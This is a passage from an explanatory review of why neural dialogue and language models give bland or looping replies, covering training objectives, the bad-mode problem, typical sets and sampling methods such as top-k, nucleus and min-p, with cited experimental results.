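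The tuned model did much worse on unseen conversations, where it still preferred "I don't know." 64.3% of the time. One of the main changes in tuning was to turn off most of the dropout, a technique that disables random parts of the network during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise examples. Much of the improvement on the training data may therefore be memorisation.

It is also unclear whether a good model should pass this test. A model that has learned how people talk about their weekends should give a low probability to any one person's answer, including the one in the data. The test is more informative for a question such as "What color is grass?", which Khayrallah and Sedoc use to illustrate Grice's maxims, because that question has few good replies. In any case, tuning made little difference to human judges. In direct comparisons, they preferred the baseline's reply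 and the tuned model's reply about 36% of the time each and called the rest ties.

The training objective is still partly the cause of generic replies, since it has no term that penalises a reply for suiting every message. But the decoding method also matters, because a model trained on the same objective gives varied replies under sampling and generic ones under a search for the most probable reply.

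### Weak use of context

Even a modest failure to use the message can also make a generic reply the most probable one. Suppose nobody answers the weekend question with "I don't know", but the phrase makes up 0.45% of replies to messages in general. A model that made full use of the question would give the phrase a probability of zero. If a model instead puts 80% of the weight on how people answer this question and 20% on how people reply in general, it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.09% and each specific answer about the weekend less than 0.08%.

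There is good evidence that older models made weak use of context. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) altered the conversation history in ten ways, including shuffling words and removing or reordering turns. Across four datasets, most of these changes rarely had much effect on the common models of the time. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) found that models often failed to encode the conversation history well. The problem was particularly severe in small models trained only on dialogue, and only occasional in large pre-trained ones. Weak use of context therefore explains a reply like "I'm fine" from a 2015 model better than it explains a dull reply from a current assistant.

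Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, ran an experiment relevant to both context and splitting. They trained an English–German translation system, which normally gives full-length translations, on data in which they had randomly re-paired some of the sentences, then compared the length of its output with that of the human references.

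| System | Length of output relative to human text |
|---|---|
| Translation, correct pairs | 98.9% |
| 25% of pairs shuffled | 97.9% |
| 50% shuffled | 96.6% |
| 75% shuffled | 92.6% |
| 100% shuffled | 74.0% |
| Dialogue model (film scripts) | 81.3% |

The words also became more common and less varied. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that dialogue models produce bland replies because a message has many plausible answers. But shuffling both gives each input many possible outputs and makes the input less informative, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Most of the shortening came in the last step, when the input carried no information about the output. A large amount of noise does limited harm if it is spread over many different outputs. With 75% of the pairs shuffled, the system still translated, though less well, because the wrong translations were scattered across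 millions of sentences and the right one still stood out.

### Generic training data

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, look for the cause of generic replies in the training data. They distinguish messages that have many different replies, such as "What did you do today?", from replies that follow many different messages, such as "I don't know". Likelihood training rewards a model for learning the whole spread of replies to a message, so their claim that messages with many replies force a model to learn some "average" of them is not quite right.

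Their filter calculates the entropy of the replies to each message, and of the messages before each reply, then removes pairs above a threshold. They expected generic replies, which follow many different messages, to be a smaller problem than messages with many different replies, but filtering on generic replies worked best. Removing about 7% of the DailyDialog pairs raised the average reply length from 8.6 to 10.9 words and improved 16 of 17 automatic measures. Filtering on the messages helped much less.

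Csaky and colleagues left human evaluation for later work, and Khayrallah and Sedoc's results suggest a more modest benefit. Filtering reduced the baseline's preference for "I don't know." from 71.5% to 62.1% on the training data, so most of the problem remained. In the earlier table, the filtered and tuned model was the most interesting of the four but the least coherent. Some of the exchanges the filter removed were probably useful, since "I don't know" is often the right reply.

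### Over-confidence

Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, propose that models assign too much probability to the most likely next token. When they plotted a model's token probabilities during its reply to one message, the top probability tended to grow as the reply went on. They call this a snowball effect, in which one poor choice of token distorts the next.

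The evidence is thin, consisting of plots for a single message from one model with an attention mechanism and one without. The later words of a reply are also often easier to predict, so "know" should have a high probability after "I don't". Giulianelli and colleagues found that DialoGPT's replies varied more than people's, which also counts against over-confidence as a general explanation, although DialoGPT is a different kind of model.

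A follow-up, *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019), traces over-confidence more specifically to the imbalance between common and rare tokens in training, which favours the common ones. Wu and colleagues make a related argument. In their *Metropolis* example, "film" appears in several replies and "background" in only one, so a model that learns what the replies share will favour "film". Their mathematical version treats the words in a reply as independent of each other, so it is only suggestive.

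Jiang and de Rijke proposed remedies including label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability for tokens other than the correct one. They did not test it on dull replies. Khayrallah and Sedoc's best model on the unfiltered data used twice as much label smoothing as the baseline, which fits the idea, but they also changed dropout.

### How a conversation gets stuck

A generic reply can also make later replies worse, because it becomes part of their context. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let two chatbots talk to each other. In one conversation, the first bot asked the second its age. The second said it was 16, and the first questioned the answer. The second replied, "I don't know what you are talking about." The first responded, "You don't know what you are saying," and they kept repeating these two lines. In another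 conversation, both bots kept saying "See you later."

"I don't know what you are talking about" gives the other speaker nothing specific to respond to, so the most probable response is likely to be generic too. The bots also used only the previous two turns as context, and their search method had no randomness, so once the same two turns came up again in the same order, every turn after them had to repeat as well. Loops can also occur without dull replies. A later version of the system got caught in a cycle of asking and answering questions about names and ages.

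Both stuck conversations came from a system that already used the mutual-information remedy. The researchers started conversations from 1,000 messages and counted the turns until a bot used a stock phrase such as "I don't know" or nearly repeated itself. The average was 2.68 turns for an ordinary likelihood-trained model, 3.40 with the mutual-information remedy, and 4.48 after further training with a reward for avoiding dull or repetitive replies. The last figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the reward and the measurement used similar lists of dull phrases.

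Human judges also preferred the further-trained system to the mutual-information system, mainly over several turns. When comparing single replies, they chose the further-trained system's 40% of the time and the mutual-information system's 36% of the time. When comparing whole conversations of five turns, they chose the further-trained system's 72% of the time and the mutual-information system's 12% of the time. A human partner would probably break many of these loops by changing the subject, but would then have to supply most of the conversation's new material.

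## Why the most probable text does not read like human text

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. But that sequence would turn up only once in about 1.5 × 10²² attempts. Most attempts give around 60 heads. Any one sequence with exactly 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable than all heads, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences.

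Yoshida (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, uses this coin to introduce the odd behaviour of language models' most probable outputs. The comparison is easier in terms of surprise, the negative logarithm of a probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, and one flip of a fair coin has a surprise of one bit. For the 60% coin, each head has a surprise of 0.74 bits and each tail 1.32 bits. A sequence of all heads therefore has a surprise of about 74 bits, while the average over real sequences, the entropy, is about 97 bits. About 97% of real sequences have between 50 and 70 heads, and their surprise is between 91 and 103 bits.

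Sequences whose surprise is close to the entropy form the typical set:

$$T_\epsilon = \left\{\, x : \left|-\log_2 P(x) - H\right| < \epsilon \,\right\}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of sequence $x$, $H$ is the entropy, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 6 bits, the coin's typical set contains exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads sequence is 23 bits less surprising than the average sequence, so it falls outside the set. For 1,000 flips this gap widens to 234 bits, while the standard deviation of real sequences' surprise grows only from 3 bits to 9. A paragraph of text involves hundreds of token choices, many of them far more open than a coin flip, so its most probable version should be very atypical.

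### Loops in GPT-2's text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured the gap in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, using GPT-2 Large, a general-purpose model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web pages, up to 40 tokens long, and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They then used the same model to calculate the perplexity of the continuations and of human text. They also counted the passages that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row.

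| | Perplexity | Bits per token | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 0.58 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (beam of 16) | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28.94% |

The model found the output of both search methods far easier to predict than human text. People's words were sometimes easy to predict, but seldom for many tokens in succession. (Unrestricted sampling erred in the other direction, with text less predictable than people's.)

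Loops lower perplexity, because a token that continues a loop is almost certain. But they probably don't explain the whole difference, since beam search produced far fewer loops and had an equally low perplexity. It produced fewer partly because its passages were shorter. Given the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search with a beam of 32 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With a beam of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large and a version twice its size both ended the text immediately.

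Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones, each repetition raised the probability of another. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in small models trained on walks through an artificial graph. When one training example in a thousand only went round in a circle, the model's probability of going round again climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

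Simple arithmetic shows why so few examples are enough. Suppose one document in a thousand repeats a phrase forever, and that in all other documents a phrase has a 30% chance of being followed by itself. A perfect predictor would give the first repetition a probability of 30%. After six repetitions, the document is more likely than not to be one of the endless ones, so the seventh gets about 70%, and the eleventh gets over 99%. This growing confidence is correct when predicting a document that already exists, but it does harm when the program writes the document itself and always adds the most likely token. Greedy search keeps only one partial text, so it cannot switch to another. As *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes, the loop then runs until something external, such as a length limit, stops it.

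### Search errors and model errors

A program may produce a bad output because it failed to find a better and more probable one. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, calls this a search error. In a model error, the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. Holtzman and colleagues argue that search errors cannot explain GPT-2's loops, because human text is much less probable per token than the text beam search found. A more thorough search would move further away from human text.

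Stahlberg and Byrne could count search errors exactly in their translation experiment, in which more than half of the most probable translations were empty. Their method works because a sentence's probability can only fall as words are added. The program starts with the score of the translation that beam search found, explores other translations one branch at a time, and abandons any partial translation as soon as its probability drops below that of the best complete one so far. The best complete translation left at the end must be the mode. The table gives their results for 2,169 sentences. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

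| | BLEU | Mode missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (beam of 10) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Eliminating search errors made the translations much worse. Beam search did better because it often missed the most probable translation, 53.6% of the time even with a beam of 100. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", and they attribute the problem to the model's bias towards short translations. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences, about half the standard model's proportion, but the proportion rose steeply with sentence length. With the standard model, it was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

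High probability did not hurt translation quality once the length was right. Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable translation with the same length as the human one, on the roughly half of the sentences where this slower search was feasible. These translations scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. The advantage came partly from knowing the right length, which a working system would have to guess.

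Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, dispute that the model is at fault. MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding means choosing the model's most probable output. They instead drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for six translation directions. On held-out text, between 7% and 29% of sentences, depending on the languages, received at least one empty translation. For those sentences, an average of only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty.

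Each of the alternatives was often even rarer. For 47% of English–German news sentences, all 1,000 random translations were different. For Sinhala to English, which had little training data, the figure was 87%. The random translations matched human ones fairly well in length and word use, whereas beam search usually produced shorter text with less natural word statistics. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Similarly, the most probable sequence of coin flips contains no tails, even though the coin can land tails.

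### How a good model can have a bad mode

Yoshida calls this the bad mode problem: a distribution can give nearly all its probability to good outputs and still have a bad one as its mode. Let $A(x)$ be some property of an output $x$, such as whether it is good or bad. The problem arises when

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P\big(A(X)=a\big) \;\neq\; A\Big(\underset{x}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(X=x)\Big)$$

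The left side is the property's most common value among random outputs, and the right side is its value for the single most probable output. In the earlier example of scientific abstracts, where one training example in a trillion is bad, the left side is "good" and the right side is "bad".

Real training data can create this situation. Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament speeches, has 1.9 million German–English pairs. In about 0.39% of them, including one with a German sentence 884 characters long, the English side is empty. This makes the empty text the most common "translation" in the collection. A probability of 0.39% corresponds to 8 bits, so, as Yoshida points out, if translating a sentence involves more than about eight independent two-way choices, no single good translation will be as probable as the empty one.

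Developers can filter out empty translations, and a model that still produces them has made an error. Yoshida thinks the error is understandable. Europarl also contains translations that break off early, such as a German sentence about a song's lyrics whose English version is just "And". A model that learns from these that a translation may stop after one word could reasonably generalize to producing no words at all.

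The terms "search error" and "model error" don't cover this case well. By the survey's definition, a model that reproduces Europarl perfectly has a model error, because it gives an empty translation a higher probability than a good one. Yoshida proposes that a good decoding method should work even with a perfect model, meaning one that matches the distribution the training data came from. Choosing the mode fails this test on Europarl, so a more accurate model would not fix the problem.

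Tests of a Chinese–English translation model fit this account. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences got longer, but the empty translation was more often the most probable output because the probability of each good translation fell much faster. The type of fault also depended on the training data. LLaMA's most probable output often repeated the prompt. For Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the most probable output was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of 1,000 prompts.

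The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) attributes another explanation to Eikema and Aziz, among others. Even the most probable outputs have so little probability that small errors in the model's estimates decide which comes first, so the mode is more or less arbitrary. This is surely part of the explanation when 1,000 samples are all different. But an arbitrary mode should be a different kind of output each time, and in practice the same few kinds keep coming first, such as empty texts and copies of the input. Yoshida and colleagues also found fluent modes at fixed lengths, which counts against this explanation. However, they could only search outputs of up to 12 tokens, so longer texts might have other bad modes, including loops.

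Choosing the most probable text can also remove faults. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that has learned perfectly from 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. The model's most probable story has no mistakes, whereas a story sampled at random would have ten on average, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives this last chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.)

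Yoshida describes four-word sentences in which each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with 1% each. About two-thirds of real sentences contain only rare words, but the single most probable sentence uses the common word in every position. Yoshida considers this bland style a poor result for fiction but possibly the best one for a technical manual. In conversation, it resembles the "That's nice" problem.

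### Do people avoid being predictable?

Holtzman and colleagues cite Grice's maxims, the principles of cooperative conversation that also inspired Khayrallah and Sedoc's test, as showing that people "optimize against stating the obvious". People seldom write text in which every word is as predictable as possible, because it would tell the reader very little. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is an intrinsic property of human language.

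Grice's observation doesn't explain much about the mode, though it is plausible as a description of speakers. Coin flips aren't meant to inform anyone, yet their most probable sequence is just as untypical. And if people rarely state the obvious, then obvious statements such as "You are reading this sentence" are rare in the training data, and a good model should give them a low probability. A dull text must then be the most probable for another reason, either because the interesting alternatives split the probability among them or because the model is wrong. Grice's principle could help explain why people's text has as much entropy as it does, since a speaker who always adds something new is hard to predict.

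Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, make a more testable proposal. They suggest that text seems human when its total surprise, which they call its information content, is close to the entropy:

$$H(p) - \epsilon \;\leq\; -\log q(y) \;\leq\; H(p) + \epsilon$$

Quality rises with probability only up to a point. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because text with too much information is hard to process and text with too little is boring.

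They tested the idea on stories written by a version of GPT-2 and news summaries written by BART. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 random outputs. They then generated texts with a range of decoding methods, including greedy search, beam search and several kinds of sampling. Five people rated each text, judging the stories on fluency and naturalness. The raters judged more than 3,000 examples in total.

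The information content of the human stories and the model's best-rated ones clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated ones often had far less information. This also held per token, so length was not the only cause. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than those outside it (p < 0.001). The human text and the three best-rated model texts also fell inside this range more often than random draws from the model.

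This is good evidence that very predictable text reads badly, but weaker evidence that the amount of information is what makes text good. The texts with very little information probably came mostly from greedy and beam search, and raters may have disliked their loops or stock phrases rather than their predictability. Meister and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and warn that the formal theory of typical sets makes assumptions about random processes that language models do not satisfy, so the connection is only intuitive.

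The right amount of information does not guarantee quality either. A sequence of 60 heads followed by 40 tails has exactly the coin's average surprise, but nobody would take it for a real run of flips. In the spelling example, a story with ten mistakes is typical, but the version with none is better. Yoshida notes that probability alone cannot distinguish a word that is improbable because it is informative from one that is improbable because it is wrong. Eikema and Aziz's random translations were typical by construction, yet on English–German news they scored 20.5 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation, against 34.9 for beam search.

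Choosing the most probable text seems to do more harm when the task is more open. Yoshida summarises a 2022 experiment by Riley and Chiang, who hid varying amounts of the source sentence from translation systems. When more of the source was hidden, beam search produced outputs that were too short, and greedy search produced long, repetitive ones. Showing more of the source reduced both faults. Replying to a message is usually more like translating with much of the source hidden.

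### Whether larger models escape the problem

Holtzman and colleagues predicted that larger models and better architectures were unlikely to solve the problem if the models were still trained in the usual word-by-word way. Pipis and colleagues provide a partial test. They gave problems from a mathematics competition for school pupils to nine open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. The table gives the looping rates of two groups of models under greedy search.

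| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ | 30% | 10% | 4% |

All nine models looped to some extent. Contrary to the prediction, larger models clearly looped less. Training may matter even more than size, since the two 32-billion-parameter models differed ninefold in how often they looped. Some ordinary assistants not trained for long reasoning, including Phi-4, barely looped even when just ten repeats counted as a loop, though others, such as an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, did loop. All of these models are small by today's standards, so loops may well be even rarer in the leading models.

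The smaller model, OpenThinker3, learned from text written by its teacher, QwQ, but it loops more often. A perfect student would loop as rarely as its teacher, so OpenThinker3's extra loops must come from imperfect learning.

Pipis and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell which of five possible steps is right, it maximises likelihood by giving each step 14% and the restatement 30%. Greedy search then restates the fact every time. The same splitting favours "Not much" as an answer about the weekend, but here it comes from the student's ignorance rather than from people's habits.

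On a problem about pairing letters, the smallest OpenThinker3 model kept restating that the letters in each word were in alphabetical order. When the researchers gave QwQ OpenThinker3's text up to the start of the final loop, QwQ continued without looping. Out of 50 random continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, 34 of QwQ's and one of OpenThinker3's contained a key insight into the problem.

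Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, also doubts that bad modes are simply a property of language, since models for more constrained tasks can learn good ones. Eikema considers all existing explanations incomplete and points to the difficulty of generalising to contexts a model has never seen. Eikema argues that good modes are possible, but that with current data and models "they are not to be expected". Nearly every chatbot conversation becomes a new context after a few turns.

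Holtzman and colleagues' prediction is easier to judge if loops are considered separately from predictability. Larger models and better training have at least partly fixed loops. But text produced by always choosing the most likely token will remain more predictable than human text for as long as people's next words are uncertain, just as 100 heads would still be the most probable sequence under a perfect model of the coin.

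In Pipis and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature removed most of the loops but did not correct what the models had failed to learn, and the student models' solutions remained longer than their teacher's. In the artificial graph task, a model that had trouble learning the right step and sampled at a temperature of 1 still needed about 2.7 times as many tokens as a perfect learner.

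## Top-k sampling and other ways to draw a reply at random

Sampling from a dialogue model produces the reply "Not much" to "What did you do at the weekend?" about as often as people give it. But unrestricted sampling, which can draw any token in the vocabulary, sometimes draws tokens that make no sense. Suppose that at each step a model gives 95% of its probability to tokens that make sense and spreads the other 5% evenly over 50,000 that do not. Each of those 50,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, but together they account for one draw in 20 on average, so about 64% of 20-token replies contain at least one.

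Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the unreliable tail. With unrestricted sampling, GPT-2 Large continued the news story about English-speaking unicorns by turning them into cattle and quoting them as saying "Lunch, marge." In a story about stranded whales, it invented an animal called the "umidauda".

Likelihood training does little to remove the tail. Wasting 5% of the probability on nonsense adds only about 0.05 to the loss at each token, whereas giving a word that somebody did write a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred adds 9.2. The safest strategy for a model is therefore to give every token a little probability. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point, noting that the training objective makes good text likely but doesn't ensure that everything likely is good. Softmax,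 the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities in its last step, also can't output an exact zero.

### Four ways to change the odds

Top-k sampling cuts off the tail. Holtzman and colleagues credit it to work on story generation that Fan, Lewis and Dauphin published in 2018, among others. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It ranks all the tokens by probability.
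2. It keeps the *k* most probable and discards the rest.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to one again.
4. It draws one token at random according to the new probabilities.

With *k* set to 1, this is greedy search. With *k* set to the size of the vocabulary, it is unrestricted sampling.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, changes only the second step. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction $b$ of the most probable token's. If $V$ is the set of tokens that a method keeps and $q_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, all three methods use the same new probabilities:

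$$\hat q_i = \frac{q_i}{\sum_{j\in V} q_j}\ \text{ for } i \in V, \qquad \hat q_i = 0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Temperature discards nothing. It raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales:

$$\hat q_i = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability, which shrinks small ones far more than large ones. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

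The methods are easiest to compare on two invented distributions of six tokens each. In the first, the model is replying to "I love tennis" and has written "Me". The next token is almost certainly "too", but "and" would also work, as in "Me and my sister play every Sunday". The other four tokens would be mistakes.

| After "Me" | Model | Top-k (*k* = 3) | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus (*p* = 0.95) | Min-p (*b* = 0.05) |
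|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| too | 90% | 91.8% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| and | 6% | 6.1% | 0.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| neither | 2% | 2.0% | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| either | 1% | 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| of | 0.5% | 0 | 0.003% | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.5% | 0 | 0.003% | 0 | 0 |

In the second, the model has written "At the weekend I played", and all six words make sense.

| After "At the weekend I played" | Model | Top-k (*k* = 3) | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus (*p* = 0.95) | Min-p (*b* = 0.05) |
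|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | 22% | 36.7% | 27.5% | 22% | 22% |
| football | 20% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 20% | 20% |
| cards | 18% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 18% | 18% |
| chess | 16% | 0 | 14.5% | 16% | 16% |
| guitar | 14% | 0 | 11.1% | 14% | 14% |
| golf | 10% | 0 | 5.7% | 10% | 10% |

Top-k with *k* = 3 lets in "Me neither" from the peaked distribution and excludes chess, guitar and golf from the flat one, although people mention them 40% of the time. The peaked distribution needs *k* = 2 and the flat one needs *k* = 6, so no single value suits both. Holtzman and colleagues use this argument to support nucleus sampling. In real text, a flat distribution can have hundreds of reasonable words, so a small *k* makes the result bland. A large *k* admits bad words where the distribution is peaked, and rescaling makes them slightly more probable.

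Lowering the temperature almost eliminates "neither", but it also cuts "and" from 6% to 0.4%, because it can distinguish the two words only by their probability. In this example, nucleus and min-p sampling keep exactly the right words in both cases, but that depends on the settings. With *b* at 0.1 instead of 0.05, min-p would also have dropped "and".

Nucleus and min-p sampling differ more at high temperatures. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, uses the example of a sentence about rainbows that should end in the dispersion of "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, this falls to 34.4%, and less likely words such as "water" and "moisture" rise to around 3% each. Nucleus sampling keeps these words because it needs many words to reach its total probability, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

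Min-p also becomes more permissive as the temperature rises, though more slowly. If the program applies the temperature first, min-p keeps a token when its original probability is at least $b^T$ times that of the top token. With *b* at 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of the top token's probability at temperature 1 and a thousandth at temperature 3.

### Matching human text

Holtzman and colleagues compared sampling methods in the experiment where they counted GPT-2's loops. They argue that the best method should produce text about as predictable as what people write.

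| | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) measures how hard it is to tell a method's text from human text using the probability the model gives each passage and how typical people judge it to be. A simple classifier predicts the source of each passage from the 13 most similar ones. The score is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 if it is always right. Clumsy text lowers the score because people notice it, and text from a narrow range lowers it because its probabilities are too high.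 Each method's score is based on 200 passages, each judged by 20 people.

When Holtzman and colleagues first applied HUSE directly, top-k and nucleus sampling scored nearly 0, even though people preferred the text these methods produced. Both methods cut off the tail of the distribution, and almost any human passage contains at least one token that the cut-off would have removed. The passage therefore has zero probability under the method, and the classifier immediately identifies it as human. The researchers then mixed 10% of the original distribution back in before generating the passages, so the scores in the table are for slightly looser versions of top-k and nucleus sampling than the ones people use.

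Most of the difference between nucleus sampling and top-k in the table is due to the choice of *k*, though the table is often read as a victory for nucleus sampling. With *k* set to 640 tokens, top-k has a HUSE score of 0.94, compared with 0.97 for nucleus sampling. With 40 tokens, its text is about twice as predictable as human text by perplexity, and its low HUSE score probably reflects this lack of variety more than bad writing. A chatbot developer might well accept less variety in exchange for fewer mistakes, and HUSE does not measure whether that is a good trade.

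### Comparisons at equal diversity

Any of these methods can produce safer or more varied text if someone changes its setting, so a fair comparison has to hold variety constant. Zhang and colleagues treat the aim of decoding as a weighted sum:

$$G = Q + \lambda H$$

Here $Q$ is the average human rating of a method's text, $H$ is the entropy of the distribution it draws from, and $\lambda$ is how much variety matters for the task. $\lambda$ would be low for translation and higher for a chatbot.

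They gave a version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of 48 documents and had it add exactly 30 tokens to each. They used temperature, top-k, nucleus sampling and a method of their own, each at five settings. A group of 146 crowdworkers rated five continuations of the same opening at a time, and the researchers turned the ratings into more than 38,000 paired comparisons. Unrestricted sampling gave the most varied text but also the worst. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling got similar ratings at high entropy, but at low entropy nucleus sampling was rated above top-k, and top-k above temperature.

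This fits the argument about peaked and flat distributions, since a very small *k* should do the most harm where many words are possible. However, the ratings were noisy. In a check on 150 tasks, agreement between raters was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) found no significant gap in human ratings between top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling when the methods gave equally varied text. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on news text, then asked 602 crowdworkers how likely each continuation was to appear in a news article. Combining methods didn't help. By automatic measures, keeping the 500 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.8 gave almost the same quality and variety as keeping the 30 most likely at a temperature of 1.

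Nadeem and colleagues then found three properties that the methods share. They all lower the entropy of the next-token distribution and never reverse the order of two tokens by probability. Among the tokens that remain, they also keep the gaps between log-probabilities in the same proportions to one another. The researchers designed new methods that violated each property and compared them with the originals.

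Methods that sometimes raised the entropy or added noise to the gaps between token probabilities did much worse. But a method that discarded tokens at random, regardless of rank, did as well as the originals as long as it always kept the most probable token. So did a version of top-k that picked a new *k* at random at every step. Since a random *k* did as well as nucleus sampling, the results suggest that fitting the cut-off to each context is not important. It may still help avoid a rare bad word, which would hardly change an average rating, and the test used sentences of only 40 to 50 tokens from a small model.

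Zhang and colleagues' own method applied temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens, which can give different results. Suppose a text begins with A or B, each with 50% probability. The two texts that begin with A have probabilities of 10% and 40%, and the two that begin with B have 25% each. A temperature of 0.5 applied token by token leaves A and B equally likely. Applied to whole texts, it raises the probability of A to 58%, because the most probable text begins with A.

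To sample this way, the program draws complete texts, rejects the few most probable ones as likely to be repetitive, and accepts each of the rest with a chance that rises with its probability. Despite its appeal in theory, this method did worse than all the others. In another test, raters compared pairs of texts with the same total probability and clearly preferred those drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to those from unrestricted sampling. A likely explanation is that many easy tokens can offset one terrible token in a text's total probability, whereas the token-by-token methods make every such terrible token rarer.

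### Sampling in conversation

Most of this evidence comes from news and web text, but *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) included dialogue, with replies from DialoGPT. Five people rated each of 200 replies per method on an eight-point scale for how well it fitted the conversation and how natural it was. The table gives the average of both ratings.

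| | Rating |
|---|---|
| Greedy search | 4.66 |
| Beam search (beam of 5) | 4.50 |
| Top-k (*k* = 30) | 4.23 |
| Nucleus (*p* = 0.85) | 3.91 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 3.33 |

For dialogue, the search methods scored higher than random sampling, and beam search even outscored the replies that people had written. The order was reversed for stories, because greedy search fell into a loop more than 95% of the time. Fewer than 1% of dialogue replies looped, so searching for a probable reply did little harm by these measures.

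The questions probably explain much of this result. "That's nice" fits a conversation and sounds natural, and a rater who sees one reply at a time can't notice that the bot says it constantly. The experiment is good evidence that sampling makes individual replies less coherent, but it provides little evidence about engagement, because nobody asked the raters whether they would want to keep talking. Wiher and colleagues also used only one setting for each method, so top-k's lead over nucleus sampling may be due to those settings. The lead does show that nucleus sampling has no general advantage. In the story task, a nucleus of 0.85 led to loops in 15.9% of texts from the smaller of two GPT-2 models, against 2.0% for top-k.

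In *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs*, Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma (2024) had the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, take over turns in real text-message chats and in negotiations over second-hand goods. They compared its turns with the human ones on six automatic measures, including politeness, empathy and length. Relative to greedy search, nucleus sampling at 0.7 brought the model's turns 2.5% closer to the human ones on average, while unrestricted sampling moved them 2.7% further away. They found no trend for top-k.

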